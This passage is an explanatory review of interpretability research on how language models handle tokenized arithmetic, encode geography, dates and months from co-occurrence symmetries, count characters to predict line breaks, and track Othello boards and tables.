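Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 addition problems with numbers of seven to nine digits. Adding commas made the tokenizer group the digits from the right, which raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well, so familiarity with commas does not explain the gain. Extra tokens that left the grouping unchanged did not help.

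The biggest problem came when the answer had more digits than either of the numbers, as in this example.

| | Tokens |
|---|---|
| First number, 8302080 | 830 + 208 + 0 |
| Second number, 3529456 | 352 + 945 + 6 |
| Answer, 11831536 | 118 + 315 + 36 |

The tokens of the two numbers line up with each other but not with those of the answer. The answer's last token covers the tens and units, while the last token of each number covers only the units. GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of such problems right, compared with about 94% when the answer was as long as one of the numbers. In nearly all its wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth, which starts the second token, was wrong. This pattern suggests that the model was following a faulty procedure and not just guessing from similar problems.

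The model could avoid most of these errors by first rewriting the problem with commas, so it had the information it needed but regrouped the digits only when it wrote them out. The effect was weaker in a later version of GPT-4, and Singh and Strouse suggest that larger models handle awkward grouping better.

Giving every digit its own token removes the problem but means that numbers take more tokens. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) trained models with 117 million parameters on several number tasks at once. The models got 78.4% of multiplications exactly right with one token per digit, compared with 29.0% when each token held up to three digits. But with one token per digit, each problem and its answer took about 50 tokens instead of 32.

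Kreitner and colleagues also tried giving each number a single token whose embedding directly encodes its value. When the encoding used waves similar to those models learn on their own, the model got 76.7% of additions right but only 16.4% of multiplications. Addition only requires shifting each wave separately, whereas most digits of a product depend on several digits of both numbers. When the encoding instead used the binary digits of the number and its reciprocal (1 divided by the number), the model got 97.8% of multiplications right. A small network can therefore learn to multiply if its input represents the digits in a suitable form.

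### Arithmetic without written steps

Long calculations are still difficult for large models unless the models write out intermediate steps. Kreitner and colleagues tested eight leading models from 2025 on numbers with up to 15 significant digits and told them not to use calculators. The table shows how often GPT-5 gave an exact answer at its minimum and maximum reasoning settings.

| Task | Minimum: % correct | Minimum: average tokens | Maximum: % correct | Maximum: average tokens |
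|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 76.6 | 21 | 98.4 | 3,779 |
| Multiplication | 14.2 | 21 | 97.8 | 8,749 |
| Division | 6.6 | 22 | 91.4 | 16,165 |

With little or no written reasoning, none of the models got more than 23.2% of the multiplications exactly right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose tokenizer separates every digit, scored 20.6%, so separating digits is not enough to make a large model good at multiplying in one step. Kreitner and colleagues could not check whether the commercial models used calculators, so the scores without tools may be lower. OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since then.

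Some models can do extra calculation without writing down any useful steps. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, got 45% of fairly easy competition maths problems right when it had to answer immediately. Adding meaningless filler to the prompt, such as a list of counting numbers, raised this to 51%. The filler gave the model more positions at which to calculate before it answered.

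## How do models learn where cities lie and how months are ordered?

Models also use the waves and circles with which they represent numbers to represent months, years and places. For these, a mathematical theory predicts the shapes from how often words appear near each other in the training text. The theory is also relevant to an older argument about whether a model that can place cities on a map has learned a map or only many word associations.

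### Reading a map out of a model

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for coordinates inside Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave a model a place name, such as "Los Angeles" or "Caspian Sea", and recorded its internal numbers at the last token of the name. They trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from those numbers, and tested it on other places. They did the same for the dates of people, works of art and news headlines.

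The table shows R², the share of the variation that the probe's predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

| What the probe predicts | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 2, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Location of places in the US | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 |
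| Death year of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Publication date of headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 |

A more flexible probe raised the largest model's score for world places only from 0.911 to 0.926, so the linear probe missed little. Adding a question about the place's coordinates to the prompt made almost no difference, so the model seems to retrieve a place's location whenever the name appears.

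Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, found similar information in commercial models that turn whole texts into embeddings. Without training a probe, they subtracted the embeddings of a few early texts from those of a few late ones, then ranked other texts by how closely their embeddings pointed in the resulting direction. This put US State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 in roughly chronological order.

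### A map or a list of countries?

Gurnee and Tegmark raised an objection to their own result. The model might store only which country each place is in, with a separate yes-or-no signal for every country. A probe could then learn to assign a latitude of 46° north to the France signal and 0° to the Kenya signal, and draw a reasonable map. The locations on that map would come from the probe's training labels, not from the model.

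To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Guessing would give an error of 50%. For the largest model, leaving out a place's country raised the error from 7.1% to 16.4%. For historical figures, leaving out a century raised it only from 11.5% to 11.9%. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence for a map, since the model might also store which larger region a place belongs to.

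They had better evidence that the model uses some of this information. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they found a single unit whose value tracked release dates. They set it to different values while the model completed sentences saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19". This changed the predicted decade in all three cases.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much a probe could recover from word associations alone. He ran the same kind of probe on the same places and people, but used GloVe and other older embeddings, which don't change with context. For a name with several words, he averaged the words' embeddings. He also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own embedding, so towns that share a name have different embeddings.

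| Source of the numbers | R² for latitude and longitude | Median error (km) | R² for year of death | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48, 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one per article | 0.79, 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77, 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89, 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

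Much of what probes read from language models is therefore already present in fixed word associations. Barenholtz concludes that the article embeddings match Pythia on coordinates. They do on R², but their median error is twice Pythia's. R² squares each error, so it depends heavily on the places a probe gets badly wrong. The article embeddings also have an unfair advantage, because the model has to infer from the name which place or person it refers to.

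Barenholtz found that Llama 2 beats GloVe mostly by sorting places into the right countries. Guessing that each place lies at the average position of its true country would give an R² of about 0.96, better than any of the probes. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35 for Llama 2 and 0.06 for GloVe.

But a single probe for the whole world may miss detail within a country. When Barenholtz removed everything that country membership could predict from Llama 2's internal numbers and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlation within countries rose to 0.55. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe for US places scored about 0.80 with the same model, although it may have relied partly on sorting places by state. Llama 2 seems to encode roughly where places lie within a country, as well as which country they are in.

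### From word counts to shapes

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that word associations can themselves have the shape of a map, although the argument so far has treated maps and word associations as alternatives. Their three-step explanation goes from a table of co-occurrence statistics to its eigenvectors, and then to the embeddings.

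The table has one row and one column for each word. Let P(i) be how often word i appears, and P(i, j) how often words i and j appear close together. The entry for the two words is

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)].

If the words appear together as often as they would by chance, P(i, j) equals P(i)P(j) and the association is 0. If they appear together twice that often, the association is (2 − 1) / 1.5, or about 0.67.

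An eigenvector of this table is a list with one number for each word. Multiplying the table by the list gives the same list back, scaled by a number called the eigenvalue. Eigenvectors with large eigenvalues describe the main patterns in the table.

Simple embedding methods such as word2vec, an older system similar to GloVe, choose word embeddings whose dot products approximate the table. (A dot product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.) When each word gets only a few numbers, the best match comes from the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each of these eigenvectors gives a word one coordinate, equal to the word's entry in that eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue.

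The key condition is translation symmetry, meaning that the association between two words depends only on the distance between them in time or space. For example, January and February should be as strongly associated as June and July. Karkada and colleagues prove that under this condition the eigenvectors must be waves, like those in a Fourier transform.

### Four seasons by hand

Suppose a season has an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each neighbouring season and 0.2 with the opposite one.

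| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each row is the row above it, shifted one place to the right, with the last number wrapping around to the front. This table has four eigenvectors.

| Pattern | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Eigenvalue |
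|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Winter against summer | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Spring against autumn | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

We can check the second pattern by multiplying each row by it. The winter row gives 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0 = 0.8, the spring row gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the summer row gives −0.8 and the autumn row gives 0. The result is the original pattern multiplied by 0.8.

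The first pattern gives every season the same coordinate, so it doesn't separate them. The next two form an equal pair. We scale each of these to length 1, then multiply by √0.8 to get the coordinates. Winter is at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63). The seasons lie on a circle in calendar order, although the table contains only strengths of association.

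Moving every season forward by one leaves the table unchanged. This symmetry turns the winter–summer pattern into the spring–autumn pattern, so both patterns must have the same eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues differed, the circle would become an ellipse.

The last pattern adds a smaller third coordinate, which is 0.22 for winter and summer and −0.22 for spring and autumn. This bends the circle into a saddle shape, like the edge of a Pringles crisp.

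The pattern is much the same for months in real text. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) reports such a table, made from 17 million words of Wikipedia. Its largest eigenvalues were 2.17 and 1.59, followed by 0.88 and 0.76. The two values in each pair are only roughly equal because real text is not perfectly symmetric. On the main circle, the typical step from one month to the next was 31°, close to the ideal 30°.

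Karkada and colleagues found the circle in embeddings built from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia. They also found it inside Gemma 2, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters, when they gave the model prompts such as "The month of the year is January".

### Years on a line and places on a plane

Years run along a line with two ends rather than in a cycle, so their waves have to fit that line. The slowest wave mostly separates early years from late ones, and the next slowest separates the middle of the period from both ends. Together, these two waves place the years on a horseshoe-shaped curve, and faster waves add ripples to it.

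The slow waves are largest because association fades gradually with distance. Karkada and colleagues found that in Wikipedia the association between two years falls roughly exponentially with the gap between them. If σ is the distance over which association fades and k is the frequency of a wave, the wave's size in the embeddings is √(2σ / (1 + σ²k²)), which shrinks as k grows.

Wikipedia embeddings followed the predicted curves, with kinks around the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years. In Gemma 2, the years 1735, 1835 and 1935 also resembled each other, because its tokenizer gives each digit its own token. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) describes a probe that looks for curves instead of straight lines. In Llama 2, the probe recovered curved shapes for both release dates and US places.

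For places, the waves spread across a plane. Karkada and colleagues made an artificial table for the 48 contiguous US states in which the association between two states depended only on the distance between their centres. The table's main eigenvectors varied slowly across the map, much like the main patterns in word embeddings and in Gemma 2. To see the similarity in Gemma 2, they first had to set aside its strongest pattern, which distinguished states whose names take two tokens, such as New York.

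The theory also explains why a linear probe can find coordinates. The probe can add up waves of different frequencies to approximate a straight slope, such as latitude increasing from south to north. In an idealised version of the problem, Karkada and colleagues prove that a limit on the squared error falls in proportion to 1/r for a line and 1/√r for a plane, where r is the number of waves. Halving this limit therefore takes about twice as many waves for years and four times as many for places.

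This may also explain why probes did poorly on continents left out of their training. In Barenholtz's tests, their predictions for such a continent were worse than guessing its average position, both for older embeddings and for language models. A sum of waves that fits the coordinates of some continents may not fit those of another, so a probe could fail this test even if the embeddings contained a good map.

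### Deleting the links between months

If the circle came only from months appearing near each other, removing that information should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tested this with their Wikipedia table, which covered 25,000 words. They set every association between two months to 0, as if months appeared together only by chance, and left the other entries unchanged. They then built embeddings from the edited table, with 1,000 numbers per word.

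The months still formed a circle in the right order. The dot products between their new embeddings were close to the associations that Karkada and colleagues had deleted.

The circle remains because the frequency of many other words varies with the season. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". The time of year is a latent variable that affects all these words, so the rest of the table still contains the order of the months.

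For example, suppose each of the four seasons has ten helper words, such as "snow" and "ski" for winter, with exactly the same associations as the season itself. If we then set all 16 associations among the seasons to 0, including each season's association with itself, the seasons still lie on a circle. The circle's two eigenvalues are still equal, now about 8.7 each, and its radius falls only from 0.63 to 0.58.

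The deletion mainly affects the smaller eigenvalues. An embedding with only a few dimensions leaves those out, so it fills in the missing associations from the main pattern. An embedding with enough dimensions to capture every detail could also reproduce the zeros, so the result concerns embeddings of moderate size, such as 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words.

Karkada and colleagues also tried much smaller tables. They could recover the months' order from just the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words, again without any associations between months. This failed when they used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead of seasonal words, because number words do not vary with the season. The error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of seasonal words.

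The researchers chose the seasonal words by comparing word embeddings with those of the months, so the small tests show only that a few suitable words are enough. The test with 25,000 words used no such selection.

The main result has several limits. Karkada and colleagues describe the experiment as removing every sentence that contains two months, but they edited the table of word counts, not the text. Deleting the sentences would also have removed some of the links between months and seasonal words. Their counts also covered words up to 16 places apart, which may be in different sentences. They left "May" out of the calculation that finds the circle because the word is usually a verb. They did not train a language model on edited text.

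A real deletion would probably give a similar result for word embeddings, since most mentions of skiing in December would remain. Similarly, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos found in 2020 that embeddings could still complete analogies such as "king" is to "queen" as "man" is to "woman" after the researchers removed all the sentences that contained both words of a pair.

The mathematical guarantee applies when a deletion is small compared with the remaining evidence. Pairs of months account for only 144 of the table's 625 million entries, while the eigenvalues for the season grow with the number of seasonal words. If someone also removed the links between months and seasonal words, the guarantee would no longer apply. To hide the order of the months from a model, a developer would have to find and remove many indirect clues, many of them in texts not about the calendar.

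### Chords and stars

Calendar months and points on a line have simple symmetries, but other sets of words have more complicated ones. In October 2026, Storan and colleagues extended the theory to any symmetry that can be described as a group, a set of changes that can follow one another and can each be undone. Calendar shifts by any number of months form one such group.

They prove that if every change in a group leaves the associations between words the same, the group determines which patterns can appear in the embeddings. The text determines how large each pattern is, and therefore which patterns remain when the embeddings have few dimensions. For the calendar, the patterns are the waves that Karkada and colleagues found.

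Storan and colleagues tested the theory on the 24 major and minor three-note chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Moving two chords up by the same number of notes should leave their association unchanged, and so should inverting them, which turns major chords into minor ones and minor into major. They averaged the associations that should therefore be equal. The resulting table had 19 distinct values instead of 300, but it accounted for 82% of the variation in the original.

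The theory predicts two interleaved circles, one for major chords and one for minor. The chord embeddings matched this prediction with an average similarity of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. Shuffling the chord names gave 0.40. The chords were in the order musicians call the circle of fifths. A small language model trained on chord sequences had the same structure, with a similarity of 0.91.

The other new case was the night sky. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) gave seven large open models prompts such as "in star atlases X lies close to", where X was one of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. In six of the models, a probe could locate objects it had not been trained on with a typical error of, at best, 12° to 21°. For comparison, a constellation usually has a radius of 10° to 15°. The positions formed a sphere rather than a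 flat chart of the sky. When the prompts asked about other things, such as an object's age or discovery, the spherical structure was much weaker.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked whether co-occurrence could explain the sphere. If it can, the models should also contain finer patterns called spherical harmonics, which play the same role on a sphere as faster waves do on a circle. Storan and colleagues found these patterns in roughly the predicted order in five of the seven models.

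They then looked for the sphere in text. Wikipedia was unsuitable because words such as constellation names usually have other meanings there. Of 24 astronomy books, they kept the four in which associations best matched the objects' real positions. Embeddings from these four books matched the true positions with an average similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled names and 0.92 in one of the language models.

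This is weaker evidence than the chords. The researchers chose the books partly because the books showed the pattern they were looking for, and about one book in 24 would have passed their test by chance. In simulations, however, 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would have been enough to match the language model, and a large model could easily have been trained on that much.

### What co-occurrence does not explain

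The theory applies only to sets of words that have a symmetry, and Storan and colleagues acknowledge that many do not. It does not yet cover hierarchies, such as kinds of animals and plants, for which researchers have found other shapes in language models.

Co-occurrence counts can place the months in a circle but can't show which way the circle runs, because they don't record which of two words comes first. The calendar order and its reverse fit the counts equally well, just as a map and its mirror image fit the same distances. A probe gets the direction from its training labels, but a model that correctly answers which month follows March must have learned it from something other than these counts, such as word order or lists of the months.

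Language models also use context, which fixed word embeddings cannot do. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 the word "May" alone, the model's representation of the word stayed out of place on the circle in every layer. When the prompt made clear that "May" was a month, later layers moved the representation to its proper position. Using context probably explains some of Llama 2's greater accuracy with places, though its much larger training text may also contribute.

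Co-occurrence also does not explain reasoning from stated facts, such as identifying an unnamed city from its distances to other cities during fine-tuning. A later section describes this case.

The theory explains why these shapes arise but not what models do with them. Engels and colleagues found that models can work out which day comes five days after Friday by rotating a circle of weekdays, so some of the shapes are useful. The purpose of the sky sphere is less clear. In Berdnikov and Liokumovich's tests, the model with the faintest sphere, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, still placed more than 70% of the objects within 1° of their true position when asked directly for their coordinates.

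## How does a model keep track of the layout of a page?

Many emails, court rulings and source files start a new line whenever the next word would run past a fixed width. A model trained on such text has to predict those line breaks, although its input includes neither the width of the page nor the number of characters in a word. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

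### "Aluminum" or "tin"

In the paper's main example, no line is longer than 50 characters, and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word should be "aluminum", but it doesn't fit, so the model should predict a line break first. If the atomic number is 50 instead of 13, the next word is "tin", which fits.

| | "aluminum" | "tin" |
|---|---|---|
| Characters in the line so far | 42 | 42 |
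| Characters left, out of 50 | 8 | 8 |
| Length of the next word, with its space | 9 | 4 |
| Length of the line if the word is added | 51 | 46 |
| Correct next token | Line break | "tin" |

To get both cases right, a model has to represent the length of each token, add up the lengths since the last line break, infer the line width from earlier lines, and compare the space left on the line with the length of a word it has not yet written.

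The prompt never states the width. Its first line has 49 characters, and adding the next word, "the", would have made 53, so the limit is somewhere from 49 to 52. "Aluminum" would still fit if the limit were 51 or 52, so even a perfect count leaves some doubt about the line break. Haiku gave the break a probability of 0.79. In tests with widths from 15 to 150 characters, it predicted breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

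### How Haiku counts characters

Attention adds up the token lengths encoded in the embeddings. Each attention layer has several parts, called heads, that run in parallel and bring in different information from earlier in the text. Gurnee and colleagues found five heads in Haiku's first layer that do much of the counting.

For the first few tokens of a line, each of these heads attends only to the last line break. Further along, it spreads its attention over the most recent tokens instead. The amount of attention on the line break therefore shows roughly how many tokens the line contains. The head converts this into characters at about four per token, then adjusts the estimate if the recent tokens are longer or shorter than average. The heads switch over at different distances from the break, so the sum of their outputs is more accurate than any one of them. Together, the five heads account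 for 93% of the variation in the true character count, and 11 heads in the first two layers account for 97%.

A linear probe trained on all the model's internal numbers after the second layer did slightly better, with an R² of 0.985. Another probe, which had to pick the exact count from 1 to 150, was typically off by about five characters. "Aluminum" is too long for the line by only one character, so a count this rough could not reliably settle such cases.

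Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's internal numbers for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, a little like a spring, rather than the straight line that the high R² might suggest. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the averages.

A curve bending through six dimensions is a compromise that keeps neighbouring counts similar and distant ones distinct. On a straight line, 150 counts would either span an enormous range or lie too close together to tell apart. Giving each count its own dimension would separate them perfectly but use 150 dimensions. The mathematics is much the same as for the circle of months, where a few slow waves approximate a full table of similarities.

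Two experiments tested whether Haiku uses the curve. In the first, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the curve's main dimensions from one early layer. This made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. In the second, they took the part of the model's internal numbers that represented a count of 42 characters in the "aluminum" prompt and replaced it with the average for some other count. Changing six dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

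### Comparing the count with the width

At each line break, Haiku's internal numbers record a second count, the length of the line that just ended. These lengths lie on a curve, as the counts for the current line do. To find how much room is left, the model has to compare a point on one curve with a point on the other.

Attention is well suited to comparing the current line's character count with the line width. An attention head turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, and attends most to the earlier tokens whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the current token's. Gurnee and colleagues found what they call boundary heads, which rotate the curves representing count and width so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The rotation raises the similarity between matching points on the two curves from at most about 0.25 to nearly 1, where 1 means the same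 direction. A boundary head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width.

A single boundary head is not enough, because its output is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Haiku uses several with different offsets, and their combined output distinguishes all the distances that matter.

Near the end of the network, the model combines the room left on the line with the length of the word it is about to write. It represents these two quantities along perpendicular directions, like the axes of a graph. If the horizontal axis shows the characters left and the vertical axis shows the length of the next word, "tin" is at (8, 4) and "aluminum" is at (8, 9). A straight diagonal line separates the words that fit from those that don't, so the last step is a linear decision.

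Gurnee and colleagues tested this dividing line on real text. A randomly chosen place with a line break scored higher than a randomly chosen place without one 91% of the time. Some of the errors came from the model's guess about the next word, not from its counting. The researchers did not work out how Haiku combines the lengths of several earlier lines, or how it handles words longer than one token.

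### Strings that disrupt the count

The account also predicted a way to make the model fail. Some of the heads that attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to the string "@@", which marks the start of a changed passage in files that list changes to computer code. Restarting the count there can make sense. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line lengths, these heads attended to it too, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly.

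The researchers then tried 180 different pairs of characters. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately. The few that lowered it a lot, such as ">>", "}}" and "||", are mostly used in code or as separators. These pairs also tended to draw the model's attention away from the line breaks. "@@" even misled the model when the researchers asked it directly which of two pieces of text was shorter. Its answer then depended on how much text came after the "@@", as if it had started counting there.

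### Do other models count the same way?

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated parts of the study with open models, using text with lines of up to 150 characters. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, predicted 19.7% of line breaks correctly. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters predicted 63.8%, and Gemma 2 with 9 billion predicted 77.9%.

T-Tech concludes that training data matters more than size. This is plausible because Pythia was trained on the Pile, which includes source code and emails, while GPT-2 was trained on web pages, where lines rarely have a fixed width. But the models also differ in other ways, and T-Tech did not train the same model on different data.

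The better open models had similar curves, mostly in three dimensions. In several of them, the curve completed one turn in about 155 steps, close to the line length in the test. The shape researchers find may therefore depend partly on the range of counts they average over.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) used the curve to train Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Before this training, the model missed the correct place for a line break by 13.5 characters on average. Training it to move its internal counts closer to a perfect spiral, without ever telling it where the breaks should go, reduced the error to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on the correct answers reduced it to 4.6.

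A neater spiral does not explain the improvement, though. When Todd and colleagues copied only the neater spiral into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. The model with the lowest error also had a less perfect spiral than the one trained on the shape. Training on the shape must have changed something else that the model uses.

Models also compare lengths this way in tasks without line breaks. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters to write sentences with a set number of words. They found three attention heads whose combined output grew as the end of the sentence approached.

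These heads also work when the prompt doesn't state a length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two random strings of equal length and the start of a third, and the model predicted that the third would end at about the same length. When they replaced the internal numbers at the ends of the first two strings with those from shorter strings, the model predicted an earlier end for the third. The heads compared two curves in the same way as Haiku's boundary heads. They were also active when the model laid out tables in plain text.

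### Learning a board from a list of moves

A line of text has one dimension, but a page or a game board has two. The best-known evidence that a model can learn a two-dimensional layout comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a 64-square board. A new disc flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a row, so a disc can change colour many times.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. Each token named the square where a player had placed a disc. The input never included the board, the colours or the rules, but the model learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy. The legal moves depended on the colour of each disc, which was a latent variable.

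Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) gives their error rates as 1.7% for the trained model and 26.2% for a model with random weights. These probes were nonlinear, and linear ones did badly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda and colleagues found out why. The model records each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Legal moves depend on this distinction, and linear probes for it worked well.

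*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks how much of this success a probe could have achieved without information about flipped discs. A linear probe for black and white scored 74.5%, no better than a baseline that uses only where each player has placed discs. A linear probe for the current player's discs and the opponent's scored 98.6%. This closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, so the model does keep track of the flips.

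In both original studies, the researchers also changed squares in the model's internal representation of the board, and its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The model therefore uses this representation to predict moves.

It is less clear whether the model has learned the whole board in a form it can use for other purposes. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training Othello models on small new tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board. If a model relies on the board, it should give the same answer to any two lists of moves that lead to the same position. Their Transformer did so 70.3% of the time, while a copy trained only on the new tasks did so 70.8% of the time. The model trained on Othello games was also worse at giving different answers for different positions, scoring 62.4% against the copy's 84.3%.

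Vafa and colleagues also trained a model to output the full board. It often got squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one. They conclude that these models recover only "enough of" the board to predict legal moves.

These findings are compatible. The probes and interventions show that a model can represent most squares and use that representation to choose moves, but the tests on new tasks show that it may not use it when learning something else. Training rewards only correct predictions of the next move, so it does little to make the model distinguish two boards that allow the same moves.

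### Tables and grids in plain text

A model receives a table as a sequence of tokens, so a cell printed directly below another comes a whole row later, at a distance that depends on the table's width. To find the lower cell, the model has to count or rely on labels.

Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026), in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, measured how much the way a table is written out affects a model's answers. They gave three small open models tables with 256 cells and asked questions such as what salary appears in the row for Bob. They wrote out each table twice, once row by row and once column by column with each column's heading next to its values.

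For tables with 64 rows and 4 columns, writing row by row was better by 42 to 54 percentage points. For tables with 4 rows and 64 columns, writing column by column was better by 35 to 59 points. For each shape, the table shows where one model's answers came from in the worse format.

| Format and shape | Right row | Right column | Right cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row by row, 4 rows and 64 columns | 69.0% | 4.0% | 2.7% |
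| Column by column, 64 rows and 4 columns | 7.0% | 77.0% | 6.7% |

Picking a cell at random would give the correct one of 64 rows, or of 64 columns, 1.6% of the time. When the text grouped cells by row, the model could identify the row but mostly not the column, and the reverse was true when the text grouped cells by column. Ma and colleagues did not examine the models' internals to find out why, and larger models may do better.

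Showing a model a picture of a grid avoids some of these problems. Lo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When 2D Tasks Meet 1D Serialization*, trained one model to read grids of numbers as text and a closely related model to read them as images. Both models had to swap the rows and columns. With text, the share of completely correct answers fell from 92.7% for 12-by-12 grids to 0.8% for 20-by-20 grids. With images, it was still 90.8% at the larger size.

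The fall looks steeper than it is because one wrong number out of 400 makes the whole answer wrong. If errors were independent, a model that got 98.8% of the numbers right would produce a perfect 20-by-20 grid only 0.8% of the time. Still, the image model made far fewer errors. A picture of the same numbers without their grid layout gave worse results than text, so the image model's advantage came from the layout and not just from using images.

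*Lost in the Grid* (2026) identifies a more specific difficulty with matching positions in two separate grids. In one test, models received a game board and a second grid that marked one of the board's cells, and had to read the marked cell. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model that accepts text and images, was right 27.5% of the time with text and 62.1% with images. When the mark was inside the text of the board, its score with text rose to 85.8%, so the model could read the cell once it had found it.

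ASCII art, which is drawn with text characters, is harder still because its meaning depends on how characters line up from row to row. *Text Speaks Louder than Vision* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which models answered 8% of questions about such drawings correctly, compared with 94% for people. Models have improved greatly since then, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

Many tokenizers join runs of spaces or dashes into single tokens, so two characters that line up on the screen can be different numbers of tokens from the start of their rows. To compare their positions, a model has to count the characters in each row, as Haiku does to predict line breaks. *ASCIIBench* (2025) describes ASCII art as naturally suited to the way models split text into tokens, but these joined tokens make that doubtful.

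### Giving each token a row and a column

Large models can lose their place even in a single long line. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked three leading models of mid-2026, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, to copy strings made of two symbols. The models made many mistakes, and on longer strings they often copied well under half correctly. They did worst on strings with many repeated stretches.

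Wen and colleagues explain this by comparing two ways to copy a string. A model could find the symbol at the matching position in the original, but how far back that symbol is depends on the string's length. In a string of 1,000 symbols, it is about 1,000 tokens back. Or the model could search the original for the last few symbols it wrote and copy whatever follows them. This is easier to learn, but it fails when the same few symbols occur in several places. Attention patterns in small models suggested a mixture of the two methods.

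One remedy is to give each token a row number and a column number instead of a single position. If the copy of a string starts on a new line, each symbol is in the same column as in the original, or a fixed number of columns away, however long the string is. Small models trained this way on strings of up to 100 symbols could copy strings up to 1,000 times as long without errors. Larger models with the same change, up to 1.4 billion parameters, also copied better than ordinary ones after extra training and did about as well on common-sense questions.

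These columns are measured in tokens, not characters, so they match the visible layout only when each item takes the same number of tokens. If one row of a table contains 7 and the next contains 1,250,000, the later columns would no longer line up.

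## Can a model work out a fact that was removed from its training data?

A tokenizer hides letters and digits from a model as a side effect, but developers sometimes hide facts on purpose, for example by deleting every sentence that states a dangerous fact from the training data. A model might still work out the fact by combining hints in other documents. Experiments since 2024 show that models can do this when the hints point to something they already know well. They are much worse at combining facts about people and places that are new to them, unless they can write out their reasoning.

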